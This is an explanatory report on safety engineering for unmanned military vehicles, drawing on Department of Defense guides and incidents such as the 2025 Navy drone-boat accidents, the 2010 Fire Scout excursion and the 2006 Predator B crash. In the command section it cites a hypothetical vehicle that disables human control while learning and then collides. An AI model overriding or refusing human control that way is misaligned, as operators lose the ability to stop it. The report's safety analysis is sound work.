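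The Department of Defense's 2007 guide says that unmanned systems need to tell people from obstacles, and gives the example of a wounded soldier who has fallen near the vehicle. Its glossary distinguishes avoiding an obstacle (going around it) from negotiating one (going through or over it). A vehicle that can drive over logs is therefore especially dangerous to someone lying down, because it may mistake the person for a log. The 2021 guide keeps the requirement but drops the example, which was useful because a test with only standing people would miss this failure.

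When the software cannot reliably identify an object, it can treat the object as a person. The vehicle will then sometimes stop for a log, and an enemy who learns about this could block a road with dummies. These drawbacks are clearly acceptable in a training area, but in combat that depends on who else is likely to be on the road.

### When the steering sensor is wrong

A vehicle can receive a correct command and still go the wrong way if its steering sensor fails. The controller compares the commanded wheel angle with the angle the sensor reports, and turns the wheels until the two match. If the sensor sticks at straight ahead during a turn, the controller keeps turning the wheels because the reported angle never changes.

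As an example of a remedy, the 2021 guide describes a steering actuator for a convoy vehicle with redundant position sensing and control. A disagreement between two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong, so a third is needed for a majority vote. Redundant sensors do not help if they all share a power supply that fails, or if the vehicle slides on ice with its wheels at the right angle. Comparing the vehicle's actual path with the commanded one would detect both problems, but only after the vehicle had begun to stray.

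The driver of a crewed truck would notice the pull and correct it, so the guide calls for redundant protection to make up for having no driver.

### Stopping distance and the remote stop

Even a vehicle that does everything right needs room to stop. If it travels at speed *v*, its brakes take effect after a delay *t* and it then slows at a constant rate *a*, the distance it covers is:

d = vt + v²/2a

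The first term is the distance travelled at full speed before braking starts. The second is the distance covered while braking.

Take a ground vehicle at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, that brakes at 4 m/s². Braking takes 100/8 = 12.5 m. With a delay of 0.5 s, the vehicle travels another 5 m first, which makes 17.5 m in all. With a delay of 2 s it travels 20 m first and needs 32.5 m. The same sums at other speeds give:

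| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.5 s delay | Stopping distance, 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.6 m | 13.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 17.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 35.6 m | 58.1 m |

The short delay might be realistic for a vehicle that detects a person and brakes by itself. The long one is plausible if a remote operator has to stop the vehicle. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the operator takes one second to notice the person and press the button, the command takes another quarter of a second to travel back, and the vehicle takes half a second to check it and apply the brakes. The total is already two seconds. Relays add more, since each gateway in a network waits for a complete packet before passing it on.

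Suppose somebody steps out 25 m ahead of the vehicle. With the short delay, the vehicle stops 7.5 m away from them. With the long delay, it covers 20 m before it begins to brake and hits them at about 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h. At this distance, a remote abort would not stop the vehicle in time, though the 2007 guide is right that an abort capability is necessary if a system is about to hit a soldier.

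Driving more slowly works better than improving the brakes. With a two-second delay, the vehicle must keep to about 6.3 m/s to stop within 17.5 m, its stopping distance with the short delay. At its original speed, it would travel 20 m before the command took effect, so even brakes that stopped it instantly would not be enough.

So a remote stop cannot replace onboard sensors and brakes, at least not around people and at any useful speed. It is still worth having because it can end a malfunction that the vehicle has not detected, such as driving steadily out of its training area. A program could also set the speed limit from the delay it measures and slow the vehicle when the delay grows. The 2021 guide comes close to this in an operational example that calls for enough time to regain control of a ground vehicle after civilians enter a robotic convoy.

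The same guide's example of a kill switch requires two separate actions in a set order, to prevent accidental triggering, while an emergency stop under ISO 12100 requires only one. If the second action adds half a second to the delay, the vehicle in the example travels another 5 m. Two actions are sensible for a switch that would crash an aircraft, but one seems better for a slow ground robot, because an accidental stop usually wastes a few minutes.

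Test ranges have required safeguards beyond those in the guides. The 2007 guide reports that one range required an emergency shutoff button on a ground vehicle, and that early ground-vehicle tests had to have a commander and a driver. For initial drone flights, range officials required an independent way to cut propulsion and open a parachute. The program removed both capabilities once tests had verified the drone's safety features and safe operating limits. Removing them may have been reasonable for that drone, but an independent shutoff is most useful against failures that the tests did not reveal.

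### Add-on autonomy kits

Armies can also turn a crewed truck into an unmanned one by fitting a kit of sensors, computers and actuators. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide calls this an "applique kit" and, in its only sentence on the subject, tells designers to consider failures of the base vehicle that may be hard for the kit to detect.

A driver can feel a soft brake pedal, hear a flat tyre and smell hot oil. A kit that automates a truck built for a driver may lack the sensors to detect any of these. If worn brakes cut the truck's deceleration from 4 to 2 m/s², its stopping distance from 10 m/s grows from 17.5 m to 30 m, including a half-second delay. Even faultless software may then plan stops from that speed 12.5 m too short if it still uses the original deceleration.

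Designers could reduce this risk by having the kit measure how quickly the truck slows under braking, starting with a test before each trip, and lower the truck's speed limit when braking weakens. They could also add sensors for tyre and brake pressure. Mechanics would still have to find faults that no sensor covers, and they should probably inspect a converted truck more often than a crewed one.

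Both guides warn about reused parts, with Ariane 5 as the example, and tell engineers to look closely at the interfaces. The warning also applies to the truck, because a truck's safety record, however long, comes from use with a driver.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents during US Navy tests in California show how hard it can be for outsiders to establish a cause. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

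DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy organization responsible as saying a preliminary investigation found that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the unmanned vessel's engine. The organization stopped the training for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures. It did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command.

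That answer would determine which kind of unintended movement this was. If somebody at a control station pressed the wrong button, the vessel carried out a valid but mistaken command. If faulty software produced the message, the vessel moved although nobody had ordered it to. In either case, the engine could not have started if it had been isolated. Designers could also have made engine-start commands invalid while the vessel was under tow, much as the 2007 guide would make weapon-arming commands invalid during maintenance. A crew might want the engine available in case the towline broke, but they could restore power then. The new procedures may well help, but MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures last among the ways to reduce risk.

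In the second accident, in July, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave, riding over the stalled boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course.

David Jeans reported for Reuters that August that the boats in the collision were made by two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Four people told him that BlackSea also made the vessel being towed in June. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That account is plausible and matches the guides' warning about interfaces, but it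 comes from one anonymous source. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

Jeans also reported that the Pentagon had paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause followed the collision but does not establish that L3Harris's software caused it. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product.

The video of the July collision cannot show whether the moving boat detected the stalled one, whether anyone tried to stop it, or how long a stop command would have taken to arrive. If the boat was following its plan, it was carrying out a command that became unsafe when the other boat stalled. If someone had ordered it to turn or stop, the fault was a delay or a failure to carry out the order.

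The Navy has continued to use BlackSea's boats. Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that the company's 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft had taken part in such an exercise. DefenseScoop's sources initially suggested that this model was involved in the towing accident, but the Navy declined to confirm this.

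## Safe states, lost control links and recovery

The Department of Defense's 2007 guide and its 2021 successor define a state as the condition a system is in, such as armed or unarmed, and a mode as the kind of activity it is engaged in, such as maintenance, training or transit. A state is safe if its risk is acceptable for the current mode and surroundings. Having weapons armed is therefore unsafe in storage but safe for everyone except the enemy while the system is engaging a target. Similarly, a running engine is normal for a drone boat at sea, but it was dangerous on the boat under tow in California in June 2025.

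The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2021 guide defines a safe state more strictly than the main text does, as one in which the system can "perform no harm to humans, or other entities". An aircraft in flight can never meet this definition, because it could always crash and hurt someone. The notes to the third operational precept also require a safe state before any operation, so under the glossary's definition no armed mission could start. Programs should use the main text's definition, and contracts should probably quote it in full.

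### Which combinations to forbid

Both guides call for designs that prevent hazardous combinations of modes and hazardous changes between them, but they give only scattered examples. The table applies the idea to an armed ground vehicle, with plausible rules where the guides have none:

| Mode | Drive off, gun safe | Drive on, gun safe | Gun armed | Forbidden transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage or transport | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Directly to engagement |
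| Maintenance | Allowed | Only to test the drive | Forbidden | To any other mode with safety features still off |
| Crew training | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | To engagement with simulated targets still in memory |
| Transit | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | To engagement outside the assigned area |
| Engagement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | To storage or maintenance with the gun armed |
| Recovery | Allowed | Allowed until the vehicle stops | Forbidden | To maintenance before somebody has checked the gun |

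The bans on arming in storage and maintenance come from the guides, as does the rule about simulated targets. The 2007 guide warns that a switch from training to operations must clear the registers, or false tracks could remain in the weapon control system. The ban on arming in transit adapts another example from that guide, in which satellite positioning keeps a drone's weapons disarmed until the drone reaches a selected area. Live-fire training would count as engagement.

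Real systems have far more than three states. A vehicle with ten on/off conditions and six modes has 6,144 combinations, too many for anyone to judge one by one. Engineers need general rules, such as no arming outside engagement mode, and software that rejects any command that breaks them.

A system should be in a verifiably safe state before it changes modes. Both guides make an exception when the new mode is "safer". For example, a robot that receives no confirmation that its gun has disarmed should still leave engagement mode, even though the table forbids the resulting combination of mode and weapon state. The rules can limit software commands, but a broken part can still put the system in a forbidden state.

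### The lost-link rule

The fourteenth design precept in the 2007 guide calls for a "pre-determined and expected" response when the command link is lost or corrupted. "Pre-determined" means that the response is in the plan. "Expected" means that the planners intended it for a lost link, so an operator who can no longer see the vehicle can still predict what it is doing.

The 2021 guide includes this rule in its eleventh design precept, which requires a preconfigured safe state for every failure that affects safety. The new precept is more demanding, but the word "expected" was worth keeping because nearby pilots and troops also need to be able to predict what a vehicle will do when it loses its control link.

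A vehicle can detect a lost link with a timer. The control station sends a short message about once a second, and each valid message restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the lost-link response begins. An aircraft flying at 50 m/s covers 1.5 km during a 30-second wait. A two-second wait would cut that to 100 m, but the aircraft might abandon its mission whenever a wing briefly blocked its antenna. Designers could give each function its own timer so that, for example, the aircraft stops firing after two seconds and turns for home after thirty.

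A timer on the vehicle cannot detect that the vehicle's transmitter has failed, because commands would still arrive. The operator, meanwhile, would be looking at a frozen picture. The station could cover this case by indicating in each message whether it is still receiving the vehicle's reports.

The 2021 guide also calls for systems to alert the operator immediately when communications fail unexpectedly, and to distinguish planned silence from unexpected silence. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for hours by design, and the alert should sound when it misses a scheduled call.

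Both guides tell designers to consider keeping mission data through the failure, including the last known state and configuration. They also recommend considering a limit on how long undelivered messages stay valid, and the 2021 version adds a limit on their number. Without these limits, keeping the old state can be dangerous.

### An old order to fire

Both guides describe an aircraft that loses its link when its weapons are energised and it has an order to fire. It turns for home as planned and regains the link on the way. The question, in the words of the 2007 guide, is "Will it now execute its command to fire?" Both editions say that the aircraft and its weapons should default to an expected state, which leaves designers to decide what that state is.

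Suppose the operator sends the arming command at 12:00:00 and the link fails four seconds later. The operator does not notice and sends the firing command at 12:00:05. The aircraft has armed its bomb, but the firing command is held in a radio relay that stores messages until it can deliver them. The aircraft soon turns for home. The link returns at 12:10, when the aircraft is over its own troops, and the relay delivers the firing command.

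That command comes from the right person, arrives intact and follows the arming command in the right order, so it would pass checks on source, content and sequence even though it is too old.

| Design choice | What happens to the firing command | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the state from before the failure | The aircraft is still armed and obeys | The bomb falls on its own side |
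| Disarm when the link fails | The aircraft rejects the command because it is no longer armed | If the relay also held the arming command, both arrive in order and the aircraft obeys |
| Let firing commands expire after five seconds | The aircraft rejects the command as almost ten minutes old | The check works only if the clocks agree |
| Make relays delete undelivered commands | The command never arrives | A copy already on board would survive |
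| Cancel all earlier commands when the link returns | The aircraft rejects the command wherever it was waiting | The operator has to repeat a valid order and may lose the target |

Cancelling all earlier commands when the link is restored is the best single choice. The system can do this without a clock by numbering each connection and accepting only commands that carry the current number. A time limit is still useful because a command can arrive late even when the link has not broken. But if the aircraft's clock is three seconds behind, a command meant to expire after five seconds stays valid for eight. A jammer that interferes with satellite navigation may also disturb a clock that takes its time from the satellites.

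Disarming when the link fails adds protection against a fault in the numbering. The aircraft can keep a record of the old commands to show the operator which ones it discarded, but it should not reinstate any of them.

An order to cease fire, like a stop command to a ground robot, should not expire. An order to self-destruct can do as much harm as an order to fire, so it should expire just as quickly.

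### What the vehicle should do without a link

Once a vehicle loses its link, it can stop, hold its position, return, continue its mission or destroy itself. The best choice depends heavily on where it operates:

| Response | Aircraft | Ground vehicle | Surface vessel | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | An aeroplane crashes; a small rotor drone may be able to land | Usually safest, but can block a road and invite capture | Drifts, perhaps into a shipping lane | Floats up or sinks, depending on its buoyancy |
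| Hold | Can circle while fuel lasts, giving the link time to return | Same as stopping | Needs an engine and working steering | Can circle at depth, but radio cannot reach it there |
| Return | Often best, if its position is right and the route is clear | Needs sensors that detect people on the route | Must avoid other vessels without help | Must avoid ships when it surfaces |
| Continue | Tolerable for some camera flights, rarely for an armed one | Tolerable only on a closed route | Tolerable in empty water | Often normal, because the plan includes silence |
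| Self-destruct | Debris falls on whoever is below | Endangers bystanders | Endangers nearby vessels and spills fuel | Hard to confirm; may leave explosives on the seabed |

In one of the guides' examples, a ground vehicle that lost its command signal drove to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using rear sensors to avoid obstacles. The 2021 guide also calls for operators to be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, taking remaining fuel into account. Planners can designate these points for landing, self-destruction or other disposal. The guide also recommends alerting the operator before a system destroys itself, but the alert will not get through if the link is down. A vehicle that self-destructs after losing its link therefore needs a zone checked in advance.

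A jammer can cut the control links of ten drones at once. If their lost-link response sends all ten to the same recovery point at the same height, they may collide. Planners can prevent this by giving each drone its own height and arrival time.

A preset response can also be wrong for the failure that triggers it. Both guides describe an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure and entered its preset "safe" state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. Circling may be a reasonable response to a lost link, but a boat that cannot steer could hit anyone who tries to board it. The guides suggest a remote shut-off switch. Having the boat cut its own engine when it detects a steering failure would be simpler, because that works without a link. The boat would then drift, a problem near rocks or shipping lanes, but a crew can tow a drifting boat more easily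 than a circling one.

An unmanned vehicle needs a correct position to return home, and electronic warfare can interfere with its positioning as well as its control link. NATO fighters shot down a drone over Lithuania on the night of 15 September 2026. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, identified it as a Russian Gerbera and said Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently knocked it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (Nerozzi, 2026) reported that Lithuania had found explosives on the drone.

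The president spoke soon after the event and qualified his account with "apparently". If he was right, jamming in one country sent a live warhead into another. Long-range attack drones often follow a stored route. If this one did, the interference probably corrupted its position estimate, and a lost-link timer would have made no difference.

The 2021 guide mentions denied satellite positioning as a scenario to protect against but does not set out a response. A drone can estimate its position from its compass, airspeed and clock, but an unmeasured wind of 10 m/s would carry it 6 km off course in ten minutes. Designers should plan a separate response to losing position, such as landing in a preset area before the possible error grows too large.

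### The Fire Scout flight of 2010

The lost-link response can itself fail. About 75 minutes into a flight on 2 August 2010, ground operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes). FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the aircraft should have returned to base automatically but instead flew about 20 nautical miles north-west.

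The helicopter entered restricted airspace around Washington and was about 40 miles from the city, a Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Controllers lost contact with it for about 20 minutes. They regained control through another ground station, reprogrammed the helicopter and brought it back. The military had nearly launched fighter jets and had briefly discussed shooting it down, according to an Associated Press story in The Columbian, *Errant drone almost met by fighter jets* (2010).

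Accounts of the fault and the planned response differ. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) blamed a software flaw for the loss of contact and said the helicopter was supposed to circle. The Navy said a "software anomaly" had stopped the helicopter from following its preprogrammed procedures. One of its officers, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, said it was supposed to return to the airfield immediately. The Navy's version is probably the better one, since the Navy had the aircraft and the software. It does not explain why the link failed, though the success of the second ground station suggests that the helicopter's receiver still worked.

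The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours, and its spokesman said nothing similar had happened before. Those hours are weak evidence about the lost-link response, which runs only when the link fails. Ten deliberate link cuts at different stages of flight would have tested it better than a hundred hours of flight with a working link.

Fire Scout crews could also expect to need that response. After deployments in 2010 and 2011, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, said the program should correct data-link reliability, among other deficiencies, before fielding the system widely. The Navy restricted flights after the incident and developed a software change. The software change matters more because flight restrictions only reduce the chance that a faulty response will run.

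### Aborting a mission

An abort function stops the current operation and puts the system in a safe state. For a gun, that means ceasing fire. A drone on a collision course has to leave its flight pattern and go to another waypoint, since cutting its engine would create a new hazard. So each program needs to list what an abort stops. The 2021 guide adds that each vehicle in a group needs its own abort, in case it fails to act on a group command.

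The 2007 precept requires an abort that returns the system to a safe state "if possible", and an operational precept from 2021 includes the qualifier "if appropriate and feasible". Yet the notes to the 2021 abort precept describe autonomous modes as "always revocable by the human operator". The operator revokes autonomy by sending a message over a link, and no design can guarantee that the message will arrive, so the sensible reading is that software must never refuse a revocation it receives.

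The 2021 guide suggests a separate command pathway for the abort. A second radio on another frequency would protect against a failed transmitter or a jammer that affects only one band. It would not help if the vehicle were behind a mountain or deep underwater, or if both radios shared a damaged antenna.

A vehicle's permission to act autonomously could also expire automatically. The vehicle might be allowed to act alone for 60 seconds after its last contact and then have to begin its lost-link response. No one has to send a message to end its autonomy, but the vehicle can still do harm during those 60 seconds, and an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link. These drawbacks are worth accepting for permission to fire, but may not be for a convoy's navigation.

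Limits on where and when a weapon can fire also work without a control link. They do not protect a friendly patrol inside the permitted area, and area limits fail if the vehicle's position data is wrong.

Onboard monitors, covered in a later section, can trigger an abort when they detect a fault. They can detect only faults their designers anticipated, but some useful checks are simple. A separate program could have checked whether the Fire Scout was getting closer to base after the link failed, and it would have found the problem within a few minutes. The helicopter would still have needed another way to land or get home.

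Self-destruction is also a form of abort, and an accidental one can destroy a healthy aircraft. According to a local newspaper's summary of a Pentagon test report, carried by HeliHub (2011), pressing the space bar could start the Fire Scout's self-destruct sequence. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot described an operator pressing the key with a headset wire, but called some of the headlines sensationalist. Starting the sequence does not necessarily destroy the aircraft, but no step towards self-destruction should be assigned to the largest key on a keyboard.

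If all this fails, somebody may have to shoot the vehicle down. The US Air Force had to shoot down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers over Afghanistan in September 2009, according to Engadget. This can also fail, as Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported from Lithuania that November. Where a recall is unlikely to work, as with an armed vehicle deep underwater, a commander should authorise launch on the basis that it is the last decision a person can make.

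### Recovering a vehicle that may be dangerous

An unmanned system counts as unsafe until somebody has verified its state. This rule matters most when a vehicle returns after hours out of sight. The recovery crew may find contamination, battle damage, a weapon still on its rack, or an unexploded shell that a ground robot has picked up.

The guides give the example of a drone that tries and fails to release a weapon. They call this a "hang-fire", but that word usually means delayed ignition, which needs different handling. A bomb stuck on its rack may fall when the drone lands, while a rocket with delayed ignition may fire when a technician is behind it. The operator's display should show the rack's actual condition, because a display that shows only the last command would list the stuck bomb as released.

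Battle damage can make that display wrong as well. Suppose a fragment cuts the wire from the switch that senses whether a gun is armed. If the system treats a dead circuit as "safe", the crew will walk up to a gun that may be armed. The display should show a dead circuit as "unknown".

A cautious recovery of an armed ground vehicle might go like this:

1. The operator parks it away from people, fuel and ammunition, with the gun pointing at an earth bank.
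2. The operator disarms the gun, turns off the drive and locks any turret or arm that could swing.
3. Somebody checks the gun from a distance without relying on the vehicle's software, for instance by looking through binoculars for a mechanical flag.
4. Specialists check for contamination and explosives, fit safety pins and disconnect the power.
5. The vehicle enters maintenance mode, and mechanics can start work.

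Anti-tamper devices complicate this order. In one example from the 2021 guide, they are off during maintenance to prevent an inadvertent weapon release. The recovery crew touches the vehicle before maintenance begins, so the operator also needs a way to switch them off during recovery. If the control link is lost, the crew needs a procedure that does not depend on it. A crew under fire may not have time for these steps, and a commander may prefer to abandon or destroy the vehicle.

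Someone other than the crew may find a stranded vehicle. The 2007 guide calls for exclusion zones around the system and for plans that cover training for all personnel who could encounter it. The 2021 version of the precept no longer mentions exclusion zones, although an infantry patrol that comes across another unit's robot has no other easy way to know how far away to stay.

The 2021 recovery precept exempts vehicles that are not meant to return. This suits a one-way drone that explodes on arrival, but not one that fails to explode. Someone on the ground had to deal with the explosives in the Gerbera that came down in Lithuania, even though there was no plan to recover it. One-way drones therefore need some provision for failed missions, such as a timer that permanently disables the fuze and a marking that shows where the warhead is.

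## Who may command the vehicle and what the operator must know

Anyone who calls a drone home or disarms a robot's gun must have the authority to give the order and know what the vehicle is doing. Most machinery rules call that person the operator. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide uses "authorized entity" in its precepts instead, because a human controller "may no longer be a valid assumption" as vehicles become more autonomous. The entity can be a soldier with a joystick, the vehicle's own software or another unmanned vehicle.

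### Who grants control and who exercises it

With the new term, the 2007 guidance let autonomous systems take over any function and did not ensure a human in the loop at any level, as Demmick (2016) pointed out in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, a Navy briefing on updating the guide.

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide separates command of the vehicle from control of it. A command entity is a human in a position of authority who can grant, withdraw or transfer control of the vehicle at any time. A control entity exercises that control, and can be a person or software. "Operator" now means a human control entity. For a ground robot, the command entity might be a platoon leader. If a soldier drives the robot through a village by radio, and navigation software then drives it back along a road, control passes from the soldier to the software while the platoon leader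 keeps command.

Other parts of the guide contradict those glossary definitions. According to the notes to the eighth programmatic precept, the command entity "exercises immediate control", which is the control entity's job. The introduction also allows one control entity to authorise another. Read literally, this would let the navigation software pass the robot to a second program without anyone's approval, which reopens the gap that Demmick described. Contracts should therefore quote the glossary definitions.

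Several duties change when the controller is software. Only trained and qualified people may operate the system, but software can't take a training course, so it must be tested instead. Software also can't act on a shouted warning that a friendly patrol has moved, as a soldier can, unless the warning reaches it as data. The 2021 guide also calls for the system to detect when its controller is performing badly and alert the command entity or operator. Signs of poor performance might include late responses from a tired driver or repeated changes to the planned route by software.

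The commander also needs time to step in. If the software acts within a tenth of a second and the commander takes ten seconds to understand the situation, withdrawing the software's control can only prevent its next action.

Under the fifth programmatic precept, there should be "no circumstance" in which the system overrides human control or a request to regain it. The example is a vehicle that deactivates human control while learning to get around obstacles, and then has a collision that its operator could have prevented. The precept is right when an operator wants to take over, but too broad for safety limits. An automatic brake should override a remote driver who has not yet seen a child in the road. Elsewhere the guide allows a program to restrict people's control over autonomous functions that exist to reduce risk. Software may therefore refuse a particular movement under limits that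 people set beforehand, but it may not refuse an order to give up control.

### Checking a command

A valid command must come from the right source, arrive intact and be something the vehicle may do in its current mode. The check on the source failed in one of the 2007 guide's examples, a test with two ground stations and two ground vehicles. The controller of vehicle 1 was able to log in to vehicle 2 and control it, although vehicle 2's controller had not handed it over. The guide attributes this to ineffective validation of the authorised entity. But the controller and station were both legitimate, so a password or a list of approved stations might well have let the commands through. Each vehicle needs a current record of which station controls it and needs to reject steering commands from all the others.

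In another example with two stations and two vehicles, the controller of vehicle 1 was unknowingly watching video from vehicle 2. If vehicle 2 faced an empty track while soldiers stood in front of vehicle 1, the controller would have seen a clear road and driven into them. The commands to vehicle 1 came from its rightful controller, so checking them would not have revealed a fault. The guide again attributes the error to poor validation of the authorised entity and a lack of display notifications, but only the lack of notifications explains it. Each video frame could carry the identity of the vehicle that sent it, and the station could replace mismatched video with a warning, which would give the controller a reason to stop.

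The 2007 glossary also borrows the term "single point of control" from the American industrial robot standard, where it means that while one source of control is operating a robot, no other source can start its motion or override it. This protects a technician working beside the robot. A military vehicle cannot follow this rule completely, because a commander must be able to take control from a controller who has made a mistake or been captured. The 2021 guide calls for a single authorised entity at a time, with a hierarchy if necessary, but suggests that several people should be able to stop weapons firing during range tests and training. Both needs can be met by allowing only one entity to steer or fire while letting several stop either action.

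Two people can share a vehicle if they control different functions. The 2007 guide lists five levels of authority, from receiving second-hand images, through control of the payload (such as a camera), to full control, including launch and recovery. Moving a control station from one level to another requires as much care as changing operators.

### A handover, message by message

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide keeps the current controller in charge until the next one has confirmed receipt of all the data needed to operate the vehicle. The current controller then sends a message telling the next one to take over. The guide does not explain how the vehicle learns about the change. With that added, a handover from station A to station B could go like this:

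1. A and B open a two-way channel.
2. A sends B the mission, the vehicle's state, its known faults and the current control settings.
3. B confirms that it has everything and that its own controls match those settings.
4. A tells B to take control and tells the vehicle to accept B.
5. B asks the vehicle for control.
6. The vehicle records B as its controller and reports this to both stations.

Any of these messages can get lost. The result depends on whether the stations decide for themselves who has control or the vehicle keeps the only record that counts:

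| Lost message | Stations decide | Vehicle's record decides |
|---|---|---|
| A's instruction to B (step 4) | A stops steering while B waits, so nobody has control | Status messages still name A, so A knows to keep steering |
| A's instruction to the vehicle (step 4) | A lets go, but the vehicle ignores B, so nobody has control | The vehicle refuses B's request and tells both stations that A has control |
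| The vehicle's report to A (step 6) | A assumes the handover failed and resumes steering, so two stations have control | The vehicle rejects A's commands because it has recorded B |

The vehicle's record of its controller prevents two stations from steering at once, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is paying attention. Station A should keep watching until the report arrives. If the recorded controller stops communicating, the vehicle should begin its lost-link response.

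This sequence fails if station A has broken down. According to the guide, another operator may then have to take control, so the command entity needs a way to authorise B without A's help. That procedure needs strong protection because it deliberately does what station 1 did by accident in the two-vehicle test.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed in the Arizona desert near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, after a handover between two consoles in the same control station went wrong. It injured nobody on the ground. The drone was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, but the US Air Force flies the same type under the name MQ-9 Reaper.

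The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one console, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. The consoles were nearly identical, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
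|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Camera iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Camera iris locked |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Camera iris closes |

When the pilot's console froze, he decided to fly from the camera console, where the lever was typically in the middle. The checklist called for pilots in both seats and for matching the camera console's levers to those on his own console before the switch. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist.

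The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the timing from recorded data. Control moved to the camera console at 03:32:57, and a second later that console's lever was in the stop position. An engine-out warning appeared at 03:33:01. The station lost all data from the aircraft at 03:35:03, about two minutes after the warning.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's upper display showed no engine data, because camera operators did not use that data. The lower display listed the engine warning among others, in no order of priority. Every fault triggered the same tone, and a technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

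The pilot wrongly concluded that the camera console had frozen too. The technician then switched off the station's radio link so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure. Software took control but could not reopen the fuel valve. The aircraft had also shut down its satellite link, the backup way to reach it, to save battery power. It glided below radio line of sight and crashed. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

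The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, whom the agency required to be in the station when he flew. He had 27 hours on the Predator B, and his training record shows he had not completed the handover exercises. These findings are fair, but the design made the mistake very easy to make. In July 2004, a similar Coast Guard drone had also lost its engine after a switch between operating positions, though its crew restarted it. Crews could expect to need such handovers, because the Nogales station's log listed 16 console lockups since 12 December 2005.

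After the crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. That would have prevented this accident, but it could delay an urgent handover while the pilot looked for the mismatched lever. Alternatively, the new console could keep the aircraft's current fuel setting and leave its own lever inactive until somebody moves it to match. The engine would then keep running even if the pilot forgot the checklist. The console would need to show clearly that the lever was inactive, or the pilot might pull it to stop the engine in a fire and get no response.

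### What the display should show

The 2007 guide divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. At Nogales, the pilot perceived the loss of height and the technician heard the alarm, but neither understood that the engine had no fuel.

Both guides call for the system to report its actual status as well as its commanded status, so that an operator would learn of a bomb stuck on its rack. The 2021 guide calls for real-time status "when requested", which is a step backwards because a pilot who believes the engine is running has no reason to ask. Another precept in the same guide is better because it calls for controllers to be able to see the latest safety information for all their vehicles at all times.

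A display also needs to show when it has failed. The Predator B's consoles gave no message when they froze, so pilots had to notice that the numbers had stopped changing. A counter showing the age of the newest data would make a freeze obvious. The counter would not have helped in November 2006, when a camera fault changed the pilot's view during another Predator B landing and the pilot steered the aircraft off the side of the runway.

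For armed vehicles, the 2021 guide suggests an independent safety display that shows the vehicle's location, which entity currently controls it, its state and mode, and the status of its weapons. To be independent, the display should have its own software and power, so that the operator can still see the weapons' status if the main screen freezes.

In every phase of the mission, the operator should also know when autonomous behaviour is in use. The guide suggests labels on the controller, diagrams in the manual, or training. These can teach an operator which functions can run autonomously, but an operator who takes over in an emergency needs to know which ones are running at that moment. A short live list would be enough, showing for example that software is steering, the operator is setting the speed, and firing is locked. Without it, the operator might expect the software to brake when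 braking is under manual control.

Controls can cause errors even when the operator can see everything. The 2007 guide describes an operator who was flying a drone back towards himself to land. From where he stood, the left and right controls worked in reverse, and the drone crashed into a pond. Controls that steer relative to the operator's position would prevent this error more reliably than another on-screen warning.

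### Common controls across vehicles

The fifteenth design precept in the 2021 guide calls for common controls and displays for similar functions, such as manual override and ending a mission, and suggests putting kill switches in the same place on every platform. The rationale is that people make fewer mistakes with a familiar layout, particularly when they have only seconds to act. The pilot at Nogales had flown 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console did not have the lever that stopped his engine.

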